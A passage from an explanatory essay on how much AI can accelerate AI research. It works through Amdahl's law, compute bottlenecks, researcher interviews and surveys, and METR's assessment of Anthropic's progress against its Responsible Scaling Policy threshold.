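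These are initial speedups, and progress slows again if each advance makes the next one harder to find. Jones points to evidence that this dampens the long-run gains for the economy and Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip.

### Evidence about the strength of bottlenecks

To estimate θ, researchers need to see how output changes when the inputs to different tasks change. Benjamin Jones cites his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which did this for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It found that θ was negative in every field and about −1 in the median field, which corresponds to σ = 0.5. But that study looked at variation in the people doing the research, so the value for AI and human work could differ.

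Jones also notes that Amdahl's law combines the speeds of a computer's parts as a harmonic mean, which corresponds to θ = −1, or σ = 0.5. The result above gives σ = 0 instead because it lets people move their time between parts, while the harmonic mean keeps their time fixed. If everyone keeps spending half their time on each part, a tenfold speedup of one part with σ = 0.5 gives an overall speedup of 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5) = 1.82, the same as Amdahl's law. Moving time to the slow part raises this to 2.31. Anyone using an estimate of σ therefore needs to check whether their calculation allows people to move their time.

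Two thought experiments give a rough idea of θ for a field. If failing at any one task ruins the whole project, θ must be zero or negative. If an important task has already become vastly faster and the field has not sped up much, θ is probably well below zero. Jones gives the example of economics, where a computer can invert a large matrix in a minute that would take a person a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced millions of times faster. Jones also cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures but has not sped up drug design as a whole very much.

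The matrix example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the overall speedup also depends on how much of economists' time the task used to take. Suppose inverting matrices once took 1% of their time and is now ten million times as fast. Even with σ = 1, where there is no ceiling, research would be only 10^(7 × 0.01) = 1.17 times as fast. Before computers, economists probably avoided calculations that would have taken a lifetime, so the share of time they spent inverting matrices may well have been small.

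Jones proposes using AI benchmarks to measure these quantities. PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine learning papers, divides the work into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately. The best system at the time managed 21% of the work. Comparing the cost and success of people and AI on each task would show which tasks AI should take over. Researchers could also estimate θ by varying the effort on some tasks and seeing how much the final result changes.

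### Weak links in the wider economy

Economists use the term "weak links" for essential tasks that limit what everything else can achieve. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applied this idea to automation. In its model, σ is below 1, and the weak links are the tasks that people still do.

They connect this with a 1967 observation by the economist William Baumol. When productivity rises quickly in one industry, such as agriculture, its products become cheap and its share of the economy often shrinks. Industries that improve slowly take up a growing share, so they increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grows. The same happens to a researcher's week when σ is below 1. In the example with σ = 0.5, the fast work falls from 50% of the time to 24%, and the slow work rises to 76%.

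In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The share of tasks that people do approaches zero, but workers still earn about two-thirds of all income because their few remaining tasks are essential and expensive. Growth is steady rather than explosive. Aghion and colleagues argue that weak links can also prevent explosive growth when AI automates research itself.

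Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how much automation has contributed to growth in the United States. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also calculated that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines and people had kept improving at their historical rates, productivity growth in private businesses between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower. This agrees with Benjamin Jones's conclusion that making machines better at a fixed set of tasks achieves much less than extending them to new ones.

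The 87% figure is preliminary and depends on some bold assumptions. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a step they call heroic. They also assume that the tasks businesses automate at any time are ones where labour is more expensive than average.

Their model's results depend heavily on how fast automation goes. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, describes a weak link in research. Computers can invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to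 test.

In the fastest scenario that Charles Jones considers, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones allows for.

The list of tasks is also fixed in Jones and Tonetti's model. A new invention counts as a better way to do an old task, so a satellite-guided tractor is a better way to till the soil. They fixed the list partly because, with σ below 1, adding a new essential task can reduce output by creating another weak link. In research, though, a new method sometimes lets people skip an old task. If AI finds methods like that, a calculation based on today's list of tasks would put the limit too low.

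## AI research: experiments and computing power as the slow part

In AI research, the slow part is usually the experiment. To find out whether an idea for improving a model works, researchers often have to train a model with it, which can occupy expensive chips for days or weeks. Suppose a researcher wants to change the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Here are some invented durations:

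| Step | Before AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the proposal | 2 days | 0.2 days |
| Coding | 5 days | 0.5 days |
| Waiting in the queue for chips | 4 days | 4 days |
| Training run | 7 days | 7 days |
| Analysing the results | 2 days | 0.2 days |
| Total | 20 days | 11.9 days |

AI makes the researcher's own work ten times as fast, but the overall speedup is only 1.7, and the ceiling is 1.8.

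The queue exists because the company has limited experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas. Enough extra chips would eliminate the queue and shorten the project to 7.9 days. The run would still take a week, because each adjustment to the model starts from the result of the one before. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this serial depth. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but shortening each one takes a technical advance, such as faster chips.

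If a company's chips are already fully used, speeding up its researchers mostly lengthens the queue of experiments. Suppose the company can complete 50 experiments a week and its researchers already propose 50. If AI lets them propose 500, the company still gets 50 results a week. It would need ten times as much compute to test all the ideas. Even with unlimited compute, a line of research in which each experiment takes a week and depends on the result of the last can't include more than 52 experiments a year.

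### Forethought's interviews with AI researchers

For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies how much these limits would matter. The employees imagined that each person at their company was replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would give the company 900 times as much research labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on extra chips of their own.

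The researchers thought AI progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast. Four of them estimated how much faster a past project would have gone, and all five estimated how soon a given number of years of normal progress would arrive. Converted into speedups, their answers were:

| Researcher | One large project | Overall progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 over 3 years' progress, 2–2.5 over 10, 3 over 30 |
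| 2 | 2–10 | 3.3 over 5 years' progress |
| 3 | 8–11, possibly much more | 20 over 60 years' progress |
| 4 | 10 | 10 over 3 years' progress, 2.5–3.3 over 10 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 over 3 years' progress, 5–10 over 10 |

By Amdahl's law with s = 900, speedups of 2 and 20 correspond to inelastic shares of about 50% and 5%. So the researchers disagreed about the share by a factor of ten, though most named the same bottleneck, the time experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments. Another listed many things worth improving, including the optimizer and the choice of training data, but said testing them would still take compute.

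They also disagreed about what would happen later. One expected returns to diminish once researchers had found the easy improvements, unless compute grew too. Another expected a discovery within 3 to 10 years as important as the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Finding it would involve a lot of exploratory work, which abundant labour could speed up.

Forethought found the five interviewees through its professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The interviews took place in March 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, so the interviewees relied more on imagination than on experience. The scenario is also generous in one respect, because a real company would have to divide its chips between running AI researchers and running their experiments.

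### Learning more from the same compute

If compute is fixed, progress depends on how much researchers learn from each unit of it. Forethought asked about several ways to learn more:

| Researcher | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better allocation of people and chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5–2 | Less than removing bugs | More than removing bugs | Similar to removing bugs |
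| 3 | 2–5 | 2–4 | 10 | 10–100 |
| 4 | 2–5 | 2–5 | "Massively" faster | Little effect |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.1–1.15 | 1.15–1.2 | 1.05 |

The allocation figures are speedups of the whole project, and the others are speedups of its experiments. The answers are not always consistent. Researcher 5's four gains multiply to a speedup of about 1.5 times at most, but the same person expected ten years of progress in one or two, so most of that speedup would have to come from something else.

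Smaller runs look like the biggest way to save compute. If researchers can test an idea with 1% of the compute, they can test 100 ideas with the amount they used to need for one. Small experiments also take more time to code than to run, so AI could speed them up a great deal. But some methods work only on large models. One researcher gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2. Testing it only on GPT-2 could have led OpenAI to drop a good idea.

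Choosing experiments better could speed up research if a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, as one researcher suspected. AI copies could read the entire research literature and share ideas quickly. If one experiment in ten is useful, perfect selection would yield ten times as many useful experiments from the same compute. Nobody could select that well, because experimental results are noisy and, according to another researcher, past experiments give only limited guidance about future ones. That researcher also thought many people were already good at choosing experiments.

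AI could also watch every run and stop it once it is clearly failing. Suppose half of all runs fail and AI can recognise each failure halfway through. Stopping those runs would save a quarter of the compute, enough for a third more experiments. Even if AI recognised every failure immediately, the company could run only twice as many experiments. Large runs probably offer smaller savings, because researchers remove most bugs at small scale beforehand. Early stopping can also discard a method that starts slowly but ends up better.

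Some improvements don't need large training runs. Researchers can write better prompts, build scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), or fine-tune a model (train it a little further for a particular purpose). One interviewee said that fine-tuning uses a small fraction of compute and that a shortage of talent limits it more. But these methods build on an existing model, so their gains may stop until the company trains a better one. Another suggestion from the interviews was to have teams of AI workers write the training data for the next model. The data could be excellent, but the company would still need a large run to train on it.

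### Estimating how well labour replaces compute

All these methods replace compute with thought. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily research labour can replace research compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

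They assumed that a company chooses the cheapest mix of labour and compute for the research it wants to do. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the company uses more compute per employee, and the size of the change depends on σ:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If σ is 2, a 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages raises compute per employee by about 2%.

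This version treats a unit of compute as equally useful whatever the size of the company's best models. Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the frontier models, the most advanced ones. The number of such experiments is proportional to K/F, where F is the compute used to train those models. The equation becomes

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1−σ) ln F

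The two versions gave opposite answers:

| Data | σ using raw compute | σ using near-frontier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute price calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The model doesn't allow a negative σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean perfect complements. So labour and compute are either good substitutes or almost perfect complements.

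The conflict arises because compute became much cheaper while frontier models became much larger. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If raw compute is what matters, that share grew as the price fell, which suggests that compute can replace labour. But if the price of compute halves while a frontier experiment needs ten times as much of it, each experiment costs five times as much. If companies spend a growing share of their money on experiments even as these become more expensive relative to wages, that suggests labour can't replace them.

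Forecasts depend heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. If labour makes up half of research spending and the amount of labour rises 900-fold, as in Forethought's scenario, while research compute stays fixed, the constant-elasticity formula gives a rise in effective research effort of about 300-fold for a σ of 2.58, 15-fold for 0.89, and no rise for 0. In Whitfill and Wu's model, σ is also central to whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more compute.

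Neither estimate is reliable. Adding F to the equation changes σ drastically, which shouldn't happen if the raw-compute version is right. Whitfill and Wu say the alternative calculations give qualitatively similar results, but 0.89 and 2.58 are on opposite sides of 1. The near-frontier version has worse data. Whitfill and Wu took a ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. K/F is therefore constant in their data, even though they wanted to measure its effect. Their employee counts also include people who do no research.

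No later estimate seems to have settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and Whitfill is a co-author of their paper, according to a note from METR (2026). They say it is still uncertain whether larger training runs increase the need for experiment compute, which is where the two versions differ. The ideal test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper one would ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that experiment compute might be a strong complement to labour but leaves it out of its model.

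### The slow corporations thought experiment

Another approach is to imagine a company with less labour than today's companies and ask how much slower its research would be. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, does this with three imaginary companies.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
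| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier company | A frontier company that has expanded rapidly | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is an imagined company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one year. Each company's number of chips is set so that all three companies have the same total compute.

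The essay's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so AutomatedCorp should make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20 times. Someone who expects AI researchers to make little difference should therefore explain why SlowCorp wouldn't be much worse off than NormalCorp.

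One explanation is that companies already balance labour against compute. Similarly, a farmer with plenty of land but only a hundredth of the usual water would grow far less wheat, while a hundred times the usual water would hardly help. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argues that this probably matters little, because compute for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and has remained useful throughout. One reader objected in the comments that the number of near-frontier experiments had not grown in that way. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on the same point.

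Defenders of the essay replied that if only near-frontier experiments counted, past discoveries would be useless for today's much larger models, but developers still use transformers. They added that a company could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. Using about 1,000 times less training compute would set it back by roughly four years of algorithmic progress, which might be worthwhile if research were fast enough. Another commenter guessed, without inside information, that developers test new training methods with at least a hundredth of the final run's compute.

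Another objection is that the change is too sudden for SlowCorp to adapt. It has 625,000 chips per researcher but uses methods that evolved for companies with far fewer. A company that had always worked under SlowCorp's conditions would have automated more of its experiments and found ways to finish large training runs in a day. SlowCorp's difficulties would then make labour look more valuable than it is.

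The thought experiment addresses only the total amount of compute. It excludes any advantage AutomatedCorp would get from having 50 years to run its chips, and any trouble SlowCorp would have finishing a training run in a week. But a week-long run still takes a week when researchers think 50 times as fast. They would do almost a year's worth of thinking while they wait, and one commenter suspected that the extra thinking would improve the next experiment only a little.

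### Faster researchers and more researchers

AutomatedCorp has both faster researchers and more of them, but the extra speed is more useful. A researcher who works five times as fast can finish a chain of dependent steps in a fifth of the time. Five researchers can do that only if they can divide the steps between them.

Economists often describe this penalty with an exponent, λ. Multiplying the number of workers by N has the same effect as making the original workers N^λ times as fast. If λ is 1, there is no penalty. In the discussion of the essay, the people arguing the essay's side used 0.4, which was about the harshest value they had heard of and which they believed came from studies of software engineering. At that value, 50 times as many workers are about as good as workers who are 5 times as fast, since 50^0.4 is 4.8. In Forethought's scenario, the 30 copies would count as a factor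 of only 3.9, and the 900-fold increase in labour would count as an increase of about 117-fold.

The essay allows for a penalty that gets worse as a company grows. It assumes an exponent of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 workers and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. The fivefold and fiftyfold increases in workers then have almost the same effect, factors of 3.1 and 3.2, so the essay treats the two steps as comparable.

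Xiao and colleagues' expansion of a robot fleet from one station to eight also gives a λ of about 0.4. But the number of robots grew along with the number of agents, so this estimate doesn't isolate the effect of research labour.

Identical copies of an AI model may waste much of their effort duplicating each other's work. A commenter on the essay suggested that 1,000 research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over. Trammell similarly argues that AI agents' biases are closely correlated, even when each agent is very capable. But copies of a model can share code and results without years of training, so he expects a large one-time improvement in coordination when AI researchers replace human ones. His model still caps useful research effort, unlike a formula with a fixed exponent.

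The size of the penalty depends on how the steps of research fit together. If 100 one-day steps form ten separate chains of ten, ten workers can finish in ten days. If 50 of the steps form a single chain, no number of workers can finish in less than 50 days, though workers who are five times as fast could finish in ten. Another commenter objected that the whole dispute rested on intuitions about this structure. In the commenter's view, people who picture a long, narrow chain cite Amdahl's law and predict almost no speedup, while people who picture many alternative routes predict a large one. The commenter proposed working through simple models of both. The essay's defenders doubted that such models would add much to existing economic research and observations of how AI companies divide their work now.

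### Naam's evidence on parallel agents

In a guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion in October 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam concluded from experimental evidence that running more AI agents in parallel helps to solve many problems quickly but does much less to solve harder ones. In the clearest results he found for larger teams, each tenfold increase in agents improved results by no more than the last, and sometimes by less. He says the experiments are imperfect and he would like more data.

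Those results are much less favourable than even a λ of 0.4, at which doubling the workforce makes research 1.32 times as fast. Naam contrasts them with a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, which assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That corresponds to a λ of about 1.4, meaning that extra researchers make each other more productive.

Naam also reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the number of experiments followed a power law in tokens, the exponent would be about 0.1, so doubling the experiments would take roughly 1,000 times as many tokens. But a shortage of chips for experiments could produce the same figures even if the agents worked together perfectly. The number of experiments also doesn't measure their quality.

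Groups of agents can perform worse as they grow. According to Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, researchers at NTT Research and Harvard had agents guess a national flag when each could see only part of it. Groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, and larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed each other's guesses. However, this experiment tested reaching agreement, and a research team can try several ideas without agreeing first.

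Others are more optimistic than Naam, though nobody seems to have published a direct reply. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other. Earlier attempts at cooperation worked poorly, so experiments with agents that lack this training may understate what newer ones can do. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, in 88 hours. As Naam points out, the number of agents doesn't show how much the additional ones contributed.

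*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's estimate that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work per week as a person, because it would work about ten times as fast and never stop. Since Patel bases his case on speed, Naam's evidence about the number of agents doesn't count against it, but the limits on experiments still apply.

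Trammell says hardly anyone has studied how well research can be divided, and proposes an experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same task, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train, and measure each group's progress over a fixed period. They could see when extra agents began to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools kept larger groups useful.

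## Comparing predicted speedups with measured ones

We can check a predicted speedup against what people using AI produce. Software has the most data, because developers keep a record of every change to their code. The gain from AI is large if we count the code developers write, but much smaller if we count the finished products that reach users.

### More code than finished software

In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that 802 developers made 2.09 times as many pull requests with AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it goes in. In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but that software releases rose by only 30% and downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

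None of these counts measures value. One pull request may fix a spelling mistake and another may add a major feature, and AI may change how common each kind is. The 180% is also the top of a range, so it may not describe the same developers or tools as the 30%. But if we accept both figures, each release now involves about 2.15 times as much coding activity as before (2.8/1.3).

Amdahl's law can't explain that gap by itself, because it assumes a fixed mix of work. The extra code could be waiting for a slow later stage, such as review or testing. Suppose a team used to write and release 10 changes a month. It now writes 28, but its reviewers can handle only 13. After a year, 180 changes would be waiting, enough for nearly 14 months of reviewing. The team would notice the queue long before then and write less, review less carefully or put more changes into each release. Slow later stages can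 therefore explain a large gap for a few months, but not for years unless releases get bigger or the team throws code away.

The other explanation is that much of the extra code has low value, like the optional changes in METR's coding transcripts. Such code adds to coding activity but gives a team little reason to publish a new version.

The download figures slightly favour the second explanation, since we might expect more people to download releases if they had become bigger and better. But users have limited time to try new software, and an update can help existing users without attracting new ones. Measuring how long finished code waits before release, and how much of the extra code is still in use a year later, would help to distinguish between the explanations.

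Releases grew roughly as coding activity to the power of 0.25, since 2.8^0.25 is about 1.3. Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift at Anthropic uses an exponent of 0.5, and using 0.25 instead would lower it to 1.7. This is a reason to try lower exponents, but it doesn't refute Kwa, because releasing software isn't the same as doing research.

In METR's trial in early 2025, 16 developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The tools have improved a lot since then, so this result is now mainly of historical interest. METR repeated the experiment later in 2025, and the raw results showed some evidence of a speedup (METR, 2026). But METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early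 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

### Anthropic's fourfold claim

The best-known claims about AI research come from Anthropic. In April 2026, it published a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, for Mythos Preview. The card reported a productivity uplift of about 4, based on Anthropic's Slack poll of 130 employees. It also estimated that doubling the overall rate of AI progress would require an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times the one observed.

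Ryan Greenblatt objected to both figures in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The first problem is that "productivity uplift" can mean several things:

- how much faster employees without AI would have to work to be as useful as they are now with it, which is close to what we have called researcher uplift
- how many times larger the company would have to be, if nobody had AI
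- how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI
- what fraction of the work AI does

Ten times as many people would achieve much less than the original group working ten times as fast. Last week's work also includes tasks people took on only because AI reduced the effort involved. Anthropic published almost nothing about how it worded the question or how long people spent answering.

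Greenblatt guessed that the first measure was about 1.55, or 1.75 for engineering work alone. He thought well-informed Anthropic employees would also say something closer to 1.5 than to 4. He said he had low confidence in his estimate, and as an outsider he had never used the model in Anthropic's research.

To connect uplift with progress, Greenblatt uses two steps. Let L be the researcher uplift and C the increase in experiment compute. Then

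Software progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Overall progress = 2/3 × software progress + 1/3

Software progress means better algorithms and training methods. The final third of progress comes from using more compute for training, which faster researchers don't speed up. If L is 4 and C is 1, software progress is about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 for L gives an overall speedup of only 1.18.

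Doubling overall progress takes an uplift (L) of about 5.3 in this formula, far below the 40 implied by the system card. An uplift of 40 would make progress about 5.4 times as fast, although Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30. He also considers an exponent of 0.3 somewhat plausible, and with that exponent an uplift of 40 would still make progress 2.3 times as fast. For an uplift of 40 to exactly double progress, the exponent would have to be about 0.25.

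The disagreement may partly be about what the poll means. Greenblatt says he would accept the claim if Anthropic meant only that progress might double once employees answered 40 to a vague question. But in that case the poll figure doesn't measure L, and no formula can turn it into a rate of progress until someone works out how the two are related.

Greenblatt also objected to an argument in the card. Anthropic's scores had risen faster than usual with Mythos Preview, and according to the card, if AI was the cause, it was earlier models and not Mythos Preview itself. He thought that if weaker models had already accelerated research, a stronger one should accelerate it more.

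METR had already found, in a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, that the company's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

### Value and speed in METR's survey

In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, students and founders, how AI had affected their work. The survey ran from February to April. METR asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful work the person now delivers).

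The median answer for speed was 3. For value, METR asked in three different ways and got medians between 1.4 and 2.

METR guesses that Anthropic's employees answered a question about speed. If value and speed differed as much at Anthropic as in this survey, a fourfold gain in speed would mean a 1.9- to 2.7-fold gain in value. That range includes Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 but not Greenblatt's 1.55. However, this conversion assumes the survey's answers are right, which METR itself doubts.

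METR has several reasons to doubt the survey answers. Its own staff, who know how much developers in the 2025 trial overestimated the benefit of AI, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven people claimed gains in value of at least 10x on two or more questions. METR could see the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

People also seem to distinguish poorly between the kinds of uplift that Greenblatt lists. METR asked how many months last month's work would have taken without AI, and how many copies of the respondent a team would have to hire instead. The second answer should be larger because copies have to coordinate, but it wasn't clearly larger.

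The sample may not be typical either. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and other respondents came from its staff's professional networks. METR recommends asking managers about value, since they decide what AI tools are worth paying for. It also wants to run the same survey inside AI companies, which would show whether Anthropic's high figures come from better models or from how Anthropic asks.

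### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The strongest evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked with Anthropic's data between 12 August and 29 October. According to thezvi, a blog that quotes the assessment at length, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, measures of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. They didn't request or receive access to the unreleased models. METR accepts no payment for such work, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

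METR looked at how fast the models were improving, rather than how fast people felt they were working. It used the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Unreleased models affect this result. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. METR dated each by when most employees could first use it. The card for a smaller released model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7, and according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The newer models make it harder to believe that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued as before, which a sceptic could still argue from the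 public models alone.

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidence interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The interval also leaves out uncertainty about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. Different assumptions about this difficulty give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these fitted the data about equally well.

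Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR gives two possible reasons: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The estimate would also be lower, at 1.9/1.2 = 1.6, if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025 and its normal rate was 20% higher.

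METR's overall judgement, based partly on evidence it couldn't publish, was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Most of the staff on the project held this view, but not all. The qualifier "well-specified" matters because benchmarks consist of tasks whose results are easy to grade, and a model can improve quickly at these while improving slowly at deciding what is worth working on. METR says the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

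### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that training compute hadn't started to grow faster, so compute can't explain the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 came from using AI in research. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

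The 80% applies to the increase in the rate, so AI alone hasn't doubled progress. If the rate is now twice the old one, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0. Without AI, the rate would have been about 1.2, so AI makes progress 2/1.2 = 1.67 times as fast. For total rates of 1.3 and 3, the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.1. Researchers already used some AI in 2024 and 2025, so the speedup compared with no AI at all is somewhat larger than the speedup compared with that period.

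METR also reports that most of the gain came from people using AI as an assistant, and that AI couldn't yet make very important contributions to training on its own. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they try many more with AI. As with Gustafson's enlarged problems, people use the saved time to do more work instead of finishing earlier, so its value depends on whether the extra experiments find anything and whether the company has the compute to run them.

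Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains for themselves. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, users of the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. The average for Mythos 5 a few months earlier was half that. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. METR found that the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but also with quite different rates.

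The April system card implied that doubling progress would take an uplift of about 40. By October the polled uplift was 12, and METR estimated that progress had already roughly doubled. If the two polls measured the same thing, Anthropic's estimate of the required uplift was too high by a factor of more than 3. But part of the doubling came from causes other than AI, and the October poll may have used different wording.

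METR saw nothing to suggest that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data, training compute or experiment compute would seriously slow progress within 12 months. This is evidence against the view that experiment compute puts a low limit on how much AI can speed up research. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in its conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

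### The redactions and the threshold of two

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the argument, including most of the case for the 80%.

Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety commitments, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to determine by how much. He promised that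 Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. That analysis would be more useful for testing Amdahl's law if it reported the share of time spent on each part of the research, or how experiment compute had grown, than if it gave another benchmark trend.

The difference between a speedup just under 2 and one just over 2 has practical consequences for Anthropic, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous abilities, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic crosses that threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a filing before its planned stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

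In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, but these results are too uncertain to meaningfully distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

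### Cotra's calculation of researcher uplift

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a three-step calculation to argue that if AI has doubled progress, it must have made researchers about 10 times faster. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

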